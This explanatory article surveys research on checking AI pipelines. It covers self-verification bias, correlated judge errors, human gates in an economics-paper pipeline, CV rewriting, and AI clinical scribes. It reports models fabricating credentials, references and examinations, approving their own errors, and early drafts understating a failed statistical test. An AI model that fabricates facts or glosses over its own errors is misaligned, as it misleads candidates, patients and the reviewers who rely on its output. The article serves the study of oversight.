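Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than the errors a model makes itself. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) points out that a checker can do very well on random errors and still miss those its generator tends to make. A fair test therefore has to use the generator's real mistakes.

In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small open models answered questions about medical images from five datasets, such as what a scan showed or where a finding was. Each model then judged its own answers in a new conversation, and on average accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones as correct.

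A model might accept its own errors simply because it accepts nearly everything. To test this, Jin and colleagues had each of six models judge the wrong answers from all six, without telling it which model had written them. This produced 122,364 judgments on 20,394 wrong answers. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, they found that all six models had higher odds of accepting their own errors than other models' errors, by a factor of 2.3 to 8.5. A model that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept about 78% to 93% of its own.

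Part of this is a model's general preference for its own answers, including the correct ones. In a smaller test with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, the preference was on average about seven percentage points stronger for wrong answers. But this difference was clear in only three of the six models, and close to zero or reversed in the others.

These models accepted most of their own errors, while Tanveer's self-reviewer rejected 85% of its own. The kind of task may explain much of the difference. A reviewer can often test a maths answer by working backwards from it or redoing a step. To check an answer about an image, the reviewer has to read the image again, and it tends to repeat the same misreading. When Jin and colleagues hid a wrong answer from the model and asked the question again, the new answer repeated or was compatible with the original error 79.0% of the time. Lu and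 colleagues also found larger gains from review in logic and maths than in factual recall, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. The two experiments also used different models and instructions, so the task is only a likely explanation.

### Two checkers with the same blind spot

Two checkers can share errors, just as a stage and its checker can. Suppose that each checker misses a share m of the errors, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when both checkers always miss the same errors. The share that both miss is

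m² + ρm(1 − m).

If two checkers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, 4% of errors (0.2 × 0.2) get past both. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% get past both (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16). Out of 100 errors, the first checker misses 20. The second catches 16 of those if the misses are independent, but only eight if they are correlated.

The warranty pipeline shows how such a correlation can arise. Suppose there are 90 errors, and ten are dates that both checkers read with the month first and therefore always miss. Each checker also misses a random eight of the other 80, so it misses 18 of the 90, or 20%. Both checkers miss all ten dates and, on average, 0.8 of the other errors, for a total of 10.8 of the 90, or 12%.

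*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.39 between pairs of model judges, ranging from 0.16 to 0.60, so 0.5 is high but realistic. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent judges would be expected to fail together on fewer than one. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Two checkers that each miss 20% of errors would both miss about 12.5% at the higher correlation and 9.4% at the lower one. Independent checkers would both miss only 4%, so most of the excess remains even with different families. These correlations count wrong rejections as well as wrong acceptances, so the correlation between misses alone could differ.

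Song's results allow a similar calculation for finding errors in text. Of the 150 planted errors, the same-model review and the GPT-5.4 review had 65 misses in common, compared with about 54 if the reviews had been independent. That implies a correlation of about 0.31, some of which probably reflects errors that were hard for any reviewer to find.

A panel of judges loses strength for the same reason. If n judges have an average correlation ρ, they are worth about

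n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The nine judges with an average of 0.39 are worth about 2.2, and the 21 in *SynthAVE* about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts the value of ten open models at 3.5 independent judges, even when all ten agree. Changing the model family, the style of the instructions or the training seed (the random starting point for training) did not remove the shared errors. Choosing the most accurate models may not help either, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models' errors correlate more strongly, as do those of models from the same developer.

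### When code or an outside record is better

In the example with 90 errors, a narrow check that caught the ten misread dates would cut the number of escaped errors from about 11 to about one, a much larger reduction than another model could achieve. Code can easily find the ambiguous dates, which are those where the day and month are different numbers and both are 12 or lower. But code can't tell which reading is right, and about 36% of the dates in a year are ambiguous. If the check sent all of them to the clerk, she would have to look up more than a third of the claims.

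If the customer's email contains an order number, a program can solve this by looking up the purchase date in the shop's sales records instead of reading the receipt. The records don't depend on how the extractor reads dates, so their errors are unlikely to coincide with the extractor's. A record can still be wrong or missing, and claims without an order number would have to go to the clerk.

Extra information helps a reviewing model only if it settles the question. Jin and colleagues tested this by having five models judge answers about whether a marked region in each of 40 medical images lay left or right of the centre, or above or below it. The models gave a correct verdict 48% of the time with no extra information, 44% with a true but irrelevant coordinate, and 57% with the coordinate that decided the answer. In the remaining 43% of cases with the deciding coordinate, the models were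 wrong or gave no usable verdict, although a line of code comparing that coordinate with the midpoint would have been right every time.

A deterministic check is therefore better whenever someone can write the rule down, as with totals, date limits, or whether a quoted line appears in its source. The number-matching gates in the financial report were checks of this kind, although they were given the answers. An outside source is better when the reviewer would need the same knowledge as the executor, or would work from the same misleading input. Neither helps much in deciding whether a refusal letter gives the customer the real reason, or whether a summary leaves out something that matters.

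A second model is most likely to help with judgments like these, provided that checking the work is easier than doing it and the reviewer is capable enough to check it. Tanveer's weak reviewer and Song's result with Gemini 2.5 Flash both suggest that a cheap model from another family may add nothing. The evidence favours a reviewer from a different family over self-review, especially in a loop where the executor tends to follow critiques, because false rejections do the most damage there.

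A second model can also help without writing a review. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measures how improbable one model's answer is according to another model, which takes a single pass and no generated text. The method's score is the chance that it rates a wrong answer as more suspicious than a correct one, so guessing would score 0.5. On a broad test of knowledge, the second model's measure scored 0.73 on average, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. On some trivia questions, the first model's own uncertainty did as well or better. The experiments used only small open models. This kind of score doesn't tell the executor what to fix, but it could be used to put the most doubtful letters at the top of the clerk's queue.

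The shop can test any of these arrangements on letters that customers have shown to be wrong, mixed with letters known to be correct. It would run the existing and proposed reviewers on all of them and count the errors that both miss and the correct letters that either rejects. Then it would return the rejected letters to the drafter and count how many come back correct. The test would still leave out wrong refusals that customers never questioned.

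## Human checkpoints between stages: a research pipeline and a hiring pipeline

A shop can also put a person between the stages, for example to compare the extractor's record with the receipt before the drafter starts. Two experiments from 2026 measured the effects of such checkpoints, one in a pipeline that writes economics papers and the other in a pipeline that rewrites CVs. The reported benefits were large in both, although part of the benefit in the economics experiment comes from how the researchers counted failures.

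### Eight agents and three human decisions

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested HLER (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research), a pipeline of eight agents that starts with a dataset and ends with a draft paper. The first agent lists the variables in the dataset, the second summarises their values and gaps, the third proposes research questions, and the fourth builds the sample for the analysis. The fifth assesses identification, which is the argument that the data can show causation, not just correlation. The last three estimate the effect, write the paper and review it.

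Language models handle only the work that needs reasoning, such as proposing questions or interpreting results. Fixed code in the statistics language R builds the sample and does the estimation.

People choose the research question, approve the identification strategy, and decide whether the paper is fit to publish. The first two decisions are human checkpoints and the last is an end check, but Zhu and colleagues call all three human gates. The person has to approve the strategy before seeing the final estimates, because a striking result can make a weak method look better than it is.

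The comparison pipeline used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the same prompts for the reasoning agents. But the model also wrote the data and estimation code, and no person could intervene. Each pipeline ran 100 times, 25 times on each of four datasets. Three experts graded every run, and a majority vote decided whether it passed each criterion.

| Share of 100 runs | HLER | Comparison pipeline |
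|---|---|---|
| Question feasible with the data | 83% | 37% |
| Identification credible | 65% | 31% |
| Text consistent with the results | 78% | 29% |
| Counted as a failure | 16% | 72% |

### Refusals that did not count as failures

A run should count as a failure if it has a critical defect on any of the three criteria. In HLER, 35 runs failed on identification, but only 16 were counted as failures, so the headline figure leaves out at least 19 flawed runs.

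The likely explanation is how Zhu and colleagues scored refusals. If a person refused to approve a paper because of a design flaw, the error counted as contained. Nobody could refuse the comparison pipeline's papers, so every flaw counted against it. This rule makes sense if the aim is to keep bad papers out of circulation, but the two percentages then measure different things. The 72% is the share of runs that went wrong, while the 16% is the share that went wrong and also got past a person.

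Zhu and colleagues do not report how many runs ended in a refusal, but their results give a range. At least 35 HLER runs were flawed, if every run that failed on feasibility or consistency also failed on identification, and at most 74 (17 + 35 + 22), if no run failed on more than one criterion. Of these, 16 were counted as failures, so people presumably stopped between 19 and 58 flawed runs.

| Out of 100 runs | Comparison pipeline | HLER, if 35 runs were flawed | HLER, if 74 runs were flawed |
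|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed papers released | 72 | 16 | 16 |
| Flawed papers stopped | 0 | 19 | 58 |
| Sound papers released | 28 | 65 | 26 |
| Flawed share of released papers | 72% | 20% | 38% |

The middle column is more plausible because flaws tend to occur together. In the comparison pipeline, the 72 failed runs had 203 failures on the three criteria, an average of almost three each. If that column is right, HLER halved the number of flawed runs, and its human gates then stopped a little over half of the remainder. That is a large improvement, but well short of the fourfold reduction in failures that Zhu and colleagues report.

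A fairer test would have let a person refuse the comparison pipeline's papers too. If that person had also stopped 19 of every 35 flawed papers, about 33 flawed papers would have got through alongside the 28 sound ones, so more than half of the released papers would still have been flawed. HLER's lead would have been smaller but still clear.

Both HLER columns are based on the assumption that nobody refused a sound paper. Zhu and colleagues give no figure for false rejections, and a cautious gatekeeper could easily have made some. The grading was also only partly blind. The experts were not supposed to know which pipeline produced each run, but a record ending with a person's refusal could only have come from HLER.

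### How much the code did, and how much the people did

Another 80 runs, on two Chinese surveys, tested the fixed code and the human gates separately. Each combination had 20 runs.

| Share of runs that failed | Human gates | No human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code for data and estimation | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

Both features seem to help, and the best result came from using them together. However, the refusal rule lowers the figures in the left-hand column, because only those runs had someone who could refuse. In the right-hand column, which doesn't have this problem, failures fell from 14 runs in 20 to seven with fixed code. That is suggestive but could be chance (p is about 0.06 on Fisher's exact test). Adding human gates to the fixed code reduced failures from seven runs to four, which could easily be chance. The paper's title credits human attention,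 but its cleanest evidence is for the fixed code.

It is unclear why the code helped so much. In the main experiment, the graders gave each failed run one primary cause, and data-handling errors were that cause only once in each pipeline, so the model's own code rarely looked like the main problem. The pipelines differed much more in invented references and facts (21 runs against three), conclusions that did not match the results (18 against three) and infeasible questions (17 against four). Fixed code might prevent some mismatches between numbers and text, but it would not stop a model from inventing a reference. The human gates could, if the person at the end checked the references. HLER also had what Zhu and colleagues call "gate-specific approval agents", which the comparison pipeline lacked, so some of the benefit credited to people may come from extra checks by a model.

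The ablation did not test the three gates separately, so a pipeline with only the final decision might have done nearly as well as one with all three, or much worse. The experiment is good evidence that adding people and fixed code helps, but it doesn't show whether the people should be placed between the stages or at the end.

The benefit also varied by dataset, and was largest on population registers from Qing-dynasty China, where 88% of the comparison runs failed, compared with 16% of HLER's. Zhu and colleagues suggest that human gates help most where a model has seen little similar material in training. A search of PubMed, a database of medical research, returned two results for these registers and 18,601 for UK Biobank, another of the datasets. But the pattern is weak, because the benefit was smallest on a survey with 5,175 results, fewer than UK Biobank, and each failure rate comes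 from 25 runs.

Zhu and colleagues also offer a model of how to divide a person's effort. For each stage, a researcher spends a share λ of the available effort on that stage's gate and the rest on general oversight. The best share is

λ = ln(χnA / Z) / A,

where n is the number of candidate outputs the stage produces, A and Z are the productivity of effort at the gate and in general oversight, and χ is higher when the candidates are closer in quality. With χ = 2, A = 3 and Z = 4, the gate should get about 14% of the effort when the stage produces one candidate and 67% when it produces five. If χnA is no greater than Z, the stage needs no gate of its own. The result follows from an assumption that more candidates create more work to sort through, and the experiment did not measure anybody's effort. Still, a person who must choose among eight proposed questions probably does need more time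 than one who approves a single proposal.

### A broken assumption that reached the last gate

One HLER run tested whether a Chinese health insurance scheme for rural residents had reduced inflammation. The plan was to compare changes in a blood marker between rural residents, who could join the scheme, and urban residents, who could not. This method assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the scheme. Nobody can observe that directly, but the assumption looks unsafe if the groups were already diverging before the scheme began.

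The question was sensible and the blood test was an objective measure, so the run passed the first gate. At the identification stage, code compared the groups' earlier trends and found a large difference (t = −4, p < 0.001). The language models' early drafts understated the problem and suggested that a restricted sample might repair the analysis. Over several rounds, the reviewer agents came to treat the difference as a reason not to publish. At the last gate, the person refused to approve the paper.

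The code gave the final reviewer a measurement that did not depend on how the models described it, which in Leveson's terms is a better measuring channel than the text alone. But the warning existed before the models wrote the first draft, and the run continued anyway. Halting the pipeline whenever this test failed would have saved several rounds of drafting. It would also have stopped some projects that a different comparison group could have rescued, so it would be better to send the result to the person at the identification gate and ask for a decision.

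A person reviewing work at a gate needs more options than approving or rejecting it. *HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an earlier version of the pipeline with two human gates. If none of the proposed questions was good enough, the researcher could change the constraints and ask for a new set, which sent feedback directly to the stage that made the proposals. When two of the 14 runs failed during estimation, the pipeline stopped until the researcher adjusted the sample, which is a sensible and safe default.

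That earlier paper also reports gains made before any human check. When the question generator received the list of variables and a summary of the data, 87% of its questions were feasible, compared with 41% when it received only the dataset's name and a broad description of the field. The reviewer agent's scores for the papers rose from 4.8 to 6.3 out of 10 over successive drafts, but the same model wrote and scored the papers, so Zhu and Wang warn that the scores may be circular.

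A later HLER run ended with a correction instead of a refusal. It examined whether insurance for urban employees led older people to spend more on outpatient care. People often joined that insurance when they retired, and ill health can prompt retirement, so the data could not separate the effect of the insurance from the effect of poor health. The first drafts still claimed a causal effect, but the final paper reported only an association and toned down its policy advice.

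Neither pipeline shows how well economists would have done without AI. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) makes that kind of comparison for a related task, assessing whether published social science can be reproduced, and reports the result in its title. Adding people to an AI pipeline can therefore clearly improve its results without making them better than those of people working alone.

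### One reviewer and 60 rewritten CVs

*Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (Takano, 2026) studied a pipeline that rewrites a CV to suit a job advertisement, writes interview questions from the new CV, and then gives feedback on the answers. If the new CV contained an invented certificate, an interview question would be based on it, and then the feedback would be too. This is a strong reason to check the CV before the next stage uses it.

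The experiment used ten made-up CVs, each paired with two job advertisements. Every CV came with a list of its claims and a list of plausible items it did not contain, such as certificates or software skills, so Takano knew what was true. Each advertisement also asked for something the candidate lacked, to encourage fabrication. Three versions of the pipeline each ran three times on all 20 pairs, for 180 runs. One version was fully automatic, another added strict factual rules to the prompt, and the third kept the original prompt but stopped for a person to correct the CV and later the interview questions. The pipeline again used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model from another company, counted the fabrications using both lists.

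Without checks, 58 of 60 CVs contained at least one fabrication, and the average was 6.80 per CV. The human checkpoint cut the average from 6.88 to 2.82, but 45 of the 60 CVs still contained at least one. The reviewer caught some kinds of fabrication far more reliably than others.

| Kind of fabrication | Before review | After review | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identity details | 6 | 0 | 100% |
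| Items on the list of things the CV lacked | 47 | 14 | 70% |
| Existing claims altered | 94 | 34 | 64% |
| Dropped qualifiers, such as "basic" | 22 | 10 | 55% |
| New claims with no support | 244 | 111 | 55% |

Reviewers can easily spot an invented name at the top of a CV because the originals had no names, but to notice a missing "basic" they have to compare the phrase with the original. New claims were the largest group and often sounded reasonable. One especially effective piece of bait turned marketing experience into experience of employer-branding strategy.

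The reviewer checked numbers, credentials, qualifiers, skills, boundaries between fields, gaps, and the requirements in the advertisement, in that order. The last step probably explains one of the best results, a fall from 47% to 2% in the share of CVs claiming the requirement that Takano had planted as bait. Invented items that the advertisement had not asked for fell much less, from 0.35 per CV to 0.21, even though the reviewer had a list of them. A checklist seems to work best when it has a few specific things to look up. Checking the qualifiers required a comparison of the whole text, and nearly half of the dropped qualifiers went uncorrected.

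These results come from one reviewer, Takano, the study's sole author, who knew what kinds of error to expect and had the true facts at hand. A recruiter would have only the original CV and perhaps the candidate's phone number. Takano argues that the result is probably a lower bound because the reviewer had no software to help compare. That may be right for a well-equipped reviewer, but an ordinary recruiter with a long queue could easily do worse.

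Even this reviewer passed one CV and its interview questions without editing them, and skipped the check on another set of questions. Takano disclosed these runs and kept them in the results. Only the unedited CV affects the figures, and one CV in 60 makes little difference. One review also added a fabrication to a CV that had none. In daily work, where nobody keeps a research log, skipped checks would probably be more common and harder to see.

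The model that counted the fabrications judged 18 of 20 sampled CVs correctly. Its mistakes were about mild embellishment, which the reviewer also seemed to miss most often, so some of the 111 surviving claims may be acceptable rewording. Takano has so far reported results only for the CVs. Whether the checkpoint led to better interview questions, which is the main argument for checking between stages, remains untested.

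### A stricter prompt beat the reviewer on the count

Strict rules in the prompt cut fabrications from 6.80 to 0.92 per CV, far more than the human checkpoint did. The rules barred the model from adding unsupported facts, strengthening qualifiers, reinterpreting experience from one field as experience in another, or hiding gaps. They eliminated two types of error, invented identities and dropped qualifiers, and added almost no overhead. The CVs kept over 99% of their true claims, so the reduction did not come from writing less.

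With the strict prompt, half of the CVs still contained a fabrication, mostly a new claim that the prompt had forbidden. The prompt also did slightly worse than the reviewer on the planted requirements, with 5% of CVs claiming to meet one compared with 2%, a difference of only about two CVs. Takano recommends using both but has not tested the combination. If a reviewer removed 55% of the fabrications that the strict prompt let through, about 0.4 would remain per CV. That is probably optimistic because, as the Tempe investigators noted, rarer errors are easier to miss.

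The experiment also suggests using a reviewer's corrections to improve the prompt. The reviewer restored the same kinds of dropped qualifier by hand in CV after CV, while a single instruction in the prompt prevented all of them. Takano recorded every edit with its time and a before-and-after comparison. A team that sorted such a record each week could add instructions to the prompt to prevent the most common errors, leaving the reviewer with those the prompt can't prevent. The record would need to go to someone with the authority to change the prompt.

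### The source, the differences and the reviewer's own answer

In the two experiments, the economist did best with a test result from fixed code and the CV reviewer did best with a list of true claims, both of which were separate from the model's finished text. For a real CV, the closest equivalent to that list is the original CV, with each rewritten line shown next to the line it came from.

Marking the differences would help with the errors that Takano's reviewer missed. A program can flag any qualifier that has disappeared and any line with no obvious source. The reviewer still has to decide whether a new line is a fair summary or an invention, because the program cannot. The program also needs to mark every change, because a reviewer may assume an unmarked line is safe.

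A model that selects what to mark for human reviewers also influences their verdicts. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026), people reviewed short AI-made product advertisements for a commercial pipeline. On 60 advertisements, reviewers who saw the model's findings marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes, while two reviewers who worked without them did so in 26%. One person reviewed the same advertisements both ways, two weeks apart, and marked 57% of scenes with the findings and 19% without.

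Part of that gap is probably real defects that people overlooked. The person who reviewed both with and without the findings marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 advertisements and 12% in the last 20 when working without them, while the typical review time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With the findings, the share of scenes marked held fairly steady. But some of the gap may come from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. On a separate set of scenes that people had labelled without seeing the model's output, only 46% of its flags were correct. Agarwaal and colleagues have no such labels for the 60 advertisements and say they can't tell how many of the extra marks were correct.

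A reviewer can instead form a judgement before seeing the machine's. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026) describes how a University of Illinois team did this when correcting 2,500 training examples for models that turn questions into SQL, the language for querying databases. A model first wrote a report on the errors in each example. An expert then worked through a checklist before opening the report, and used the report only to complete the correction. A second expert checked the example with the same checklist.

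The order was a sensible precaution given how the model performed. When the model reported an error, it was right 90.6% of the time, but it found only 24.5% of the errors. An expert who began with the reports would soon have learned to trust them, and might have stopped looking for the errors the model missed. The second expert's check was also useful, because 16.2% of the first corrections failed it. But Zhu and Choi did not compare this order with the reverse, so their study does not measure how much the order helped.

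Other experiments have compared showing people AI advice before and after they give their own judgement. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge defendants from witness testimony with support from a fictitious AI system. In the first experiment, 150 participants in Spain each judged three cases. The AI's assessment fitted the testimony in the first two and contradicted it in the third. Across two experiments, wrong advice reduced accuracy most when people saw it before giving their own judgement. The participants were members of the public and the cases were invented, so the size of the effect may differ for professionals who judge similar cases every day.

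People who judge first can still be swayed by bad advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimates and then revised them after seeing an AI's. In a statistical model of 560 final answers, the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. Roughly, an expert who first put the share of tumour cells in a sample at 30% and then saw an AI estimate of 50% would settle on about 39%. The experts moved towards the AI's estimate whether or not that improved their answer, and more strongly under time pressure.

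The evidence therefore favours recording the reviewer's independent answer before showing the machine's. The recorded answer stays available even if the reviewer later changes it, so somebody can check which of the two was right more often. Showing the machine's findings afterwards keeps their main advantage, pointing out things a tired person has missed. But a tired person's first judgement may be of little use. Takano limited review sessions to about two and a half hours, but neither Takano nor Agarwaal and colleagues tested this sequence.

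This method works much better for a single value than for a whole CV, where the reviewer would have to write down a view on dozens of claims. In the warranty pipeline, the clerk could read the receipt and type the purchase date before the screen showed the extractor's version. A program would compare the two and hold the letter if they differed. At forty letters a day and 20 seconds each, this would take about 13 minutes a day. The program would also produce a daily list of dates the extractor had misread, so the people who maintain it would not have to wait three weeks for a customer to complain.

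## Clinical notes drafted by AI and signed by the clinician

A clinician who signs an AI-drafted note was at the consultation, so she can often tell from memory that a sentence is wrong. But without the recording, she can check the draft only against her memory, and she may have seen a dozen patients since.

AI scribes record consultations and draft notes for the medical record. Their use is growing quickly in American hospitals and clinics. The usual reassurance about their mistakes is that a clinician signs every note and so acts as the final reviewer.

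### One consultation from the phone call to the record

When a patient speaks to a doctor through an interpreter, an AI scribe might notice errors that the doctor can't, because the recording contains the patient's own words. For example, a man might mention on a phone call that he doesn't hear well, and the interpreter might leave it out. A doctor who doesn't speak his language can't notice the omission. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, a study with simulated consultations, two products carried 11 and 12 of 20 interpreter errors into the note. Of the ten errors in relaying a patient's words, one product repeated eight and the other repeated all ten. Audio leaves out body language and visible distress, as *Beyond human ears* points out, so at an in-person visit only the clinician can supply those.

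Speech recognition then turns the sound into text. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-language clinic where the software transcribed the heart drug nebivolol as "patient rapporteert geen lol" ("patient reports no fun"). A doctor who read that line would spot the error at once, but the drafting model might change "no fun" to "low mood", which a patient could plausibly have reported. A program could still catch the mistake by comparing the note with the patient's medication list.

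Speech recognisers have also produced sentences that nobody spoke. In 2024 Koenecke and colleagues reported that about 1% of the transcripts they made with OpenAI's Whisper contained whole phrases that were not in the audio, and that these were more common when speakers paused for longer. They tested 2023 software, so the rate is out of date, but a reviewer still can't catch an invented sentence by comparing the note with the transcript, because it appears in both.

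The drafting model can invent things too. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, and two documented physical examinations for telephone calls. In one call the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, yet the note had an examination section describing the rash. The clinician could see that this was false, and a few lines of code that flagged any examination section in a telephone note could also have caught it.

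The doctor can add a mistake of her own while editing, for example by typing "left arm" when the patient said "right". The draft still has the correct side, so a program could compare the two versions and prompt her to confirm which she meant. After she signs, the error is likely to be found only if the patient notices it or someone checks the recording.

Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, point out that signed notes feed copies, summaries, billing codes and other AI tools, so a small error can grow. A summary might shorten "possible eczema" to "eczema", and a colleague who reads only the summary won't know that the signed note was less certain. If the next AI scribe uses the record as background, the error comes back in the next draft, and a doctor who checks that draft against the record will find that the two agree.

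### How often the drafts are wrong

UC Davis Health, a Californian hospital system, tried out an AI scribe for two months in 2024. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report that 31 volunteer physicians used it for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. The physicians found omissions in 18% of the rated drafts, inventions in 11.5%, and misreported statements in 9.3%. In 19 drafts (5.3%), the physician thought an error could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. At that rate, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts would have contained such an error. One of the 19 wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes, and another added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain.

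The physicians rated drafts of their own consultations, typically about four hours after the visit, so the survey includes only the errors they noticed. It would miss an invented detail that seemed familiar to them.

Error rates per sentence look much lower than rates per note. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises work by Asgari and colleagues, who had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences from notes written by language models. They found invented content in 1.47% of sentences and judged 44% of those cases serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. The two kinds of rate are compatible because, if errors fall independently, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes will contain invented content.

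Fox and colleagues used a more aggressive count, in which language models proposed 13,678 possible errors in 565 notes. Two other model reviewers then tried to refute each of the 5,898 that seemed important. The 618 findings that remained after this review came from 31.3% of the notes. That share falls to 24.8% when invented identities and dates are excluded, which a link to the patient's record would have prevented. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. The paper is a preprint, and its lead author works at the AI company Composo.

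The 31.3% is close to the Davis result, where 32% of the rated drafts had an error that mattered, but the agreement means little because such rates depend on how strictly errors are judged. When Fox and colleagues gave the same model a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of possible errors it accepted as real rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. The share of sampled notes with a failure ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. The strict standard also discards real errors, since the physician was shown nine of the rejected findings and judged all nine genuine. A hospital therefore learns little from a vendor's error rate unless the vendor also publishes how it counted errors.

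Clinicians make mistakes in their own notes too. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's peer-reviewed comparison that found invented content in 31% of its AI scribe's notes and 20% of the notes physicians wrote for the same visits. In a study led by the Veterans Health Administration, 11 AI scribes and human clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits. NEJM Clinician reports that some recordings were hard to follow because two had accented speech, one had background noise and one had masked speakers. The human notes scored higher than the AI notes on every measure of quality, according to Fox and colleagues.

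### What gets past the signature

These figures all describe drafts. Measuring how many errors remain after the clinician signs would require comparing the signed notes with the recordings, which neither Taylor's team nor Fox's did.

The closest direct test is small and covers a slightly different task, drafting emergency discharge notes. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians worked from the same 50 AI drafts. One draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five physicians removed the passage, and the least experienced left it in. The drafts also omitted six items, but physicians writing without the model omitted the same items in 21 of 36 cases, so most of those omissions were probably unimportant. One fabricated passage is far too little evidence to estimate how often physicians miss such errors.

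The evidence that review works is better for notes from speech recognition. *For the record*, a review of the field, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This result may overstate how well clinicians catch errors in an AI scribe's notes, because a misheard word often looks odd on the page, while an omission leaves fluent text with nothing to notice. In the hiring experiment, even a reviewer with a list of true claims left fabrications in 45 of 60 CVs.

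Clinicians differ widely in how much they correct. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British general practitioners who use scribes, found that 44% of them see errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. About 41% correct nearly everything the scribe writes, while 16% correct a tenth or less. At Davis, physicians changed 9% of the words in the typical note, but individual physicians' averages ran from 1.9% to 69.3%. Of the 960 notes with editing data, 143 (14.9%) went into the record unchanged. Those may all have been good drafts, since 68% of the drafts that physicians rated had no significant problems, but the editing data don't show whether clinicians read the unchanged notes before signing them.

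### Automation bias in experiments with clinicians

Automation bias could make a clinician's signature a weaker check than the clinician's knowledge would suggest. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a grade that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten grades were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

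| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but very experienced radiologists still got more than half of the cases wrong when the AI gave bad advice. The figures somewhat overstate the harm of bad advice, because part of the gap comes from the help good advice gave. The AI was also fictitious and was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

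*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* compared wrong advice with no advice in a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Wrong advice reduced diagnostic accuracy significantly below the no-advice baseline. Correct advice raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold, although that figure probably refers to the odds. In a smaller experiment, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents with more training were much less likely to follow a model's risk estimates for written breast-imaging cases. The experiment had only 20 residents, so the size of the training effect is uncertain.

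*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in ordinary care, tested whether specialists' notes differed when a chatbot had assisted with the patient beforehand. A classifier could barely tell the assisted groups' notes from the others (p = 0.81), and the groups did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. This is some evidence that physicians don't simply copy what a model gives them. But the trial did not plant wrong advice, and physicians who ignored the chatbot would have produced the same result.

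None of these experiments had clinicians check a draft note, so applying them to scribes takes some guesswork. The radiologists followed the wrong grade even with the image in front of them, and a clinician signing a note is in a worse position because she has only her memory of the conversation. But much of a note records facts she knows at first hand, whereas grading a mammogram takes judgement. She is unlikely to accept that she prescribed aspirin when she didn't. She may well accept that the patient "denies chest pain", because patients usually say so and she may not remember whether she asked.

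*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify, and that its explanations don't reliably help. If so, quick access to the recording should help more than a warning to read carefully. A clinician could also type her diagnosis and plan before opening the draft, which would protect the parts of the note where an error can do the most harm and take perhaps a minute per patient.

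### Time saved and time for checking

The main reason to use an AI scribe is to save time on notes. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, covers 13 studies of AI documentation, two of them randomised trials. In one of the trials, Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to DAX Copilot, Nabla or their usual way of working. Task load, a questionnaire score from 0 to 400, fell by 39.9 points with DAX Copilot and 31.7 with Nabla. Work exhaustion also fell.

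The evidence that AI scribes save time is weaker. Pooled across studies, the saving in documentation time was 0.24 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a saving of 1.10 to an increase of 0.61. The pooled effect on burnout was also too variable to predict with confidence that another hospital would benefit. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, which followed 263 clinicians in six health systems, the share with burnout dropped from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. The study had no comparison group, so some of the drop could be due to enthusiasm for a new tool.

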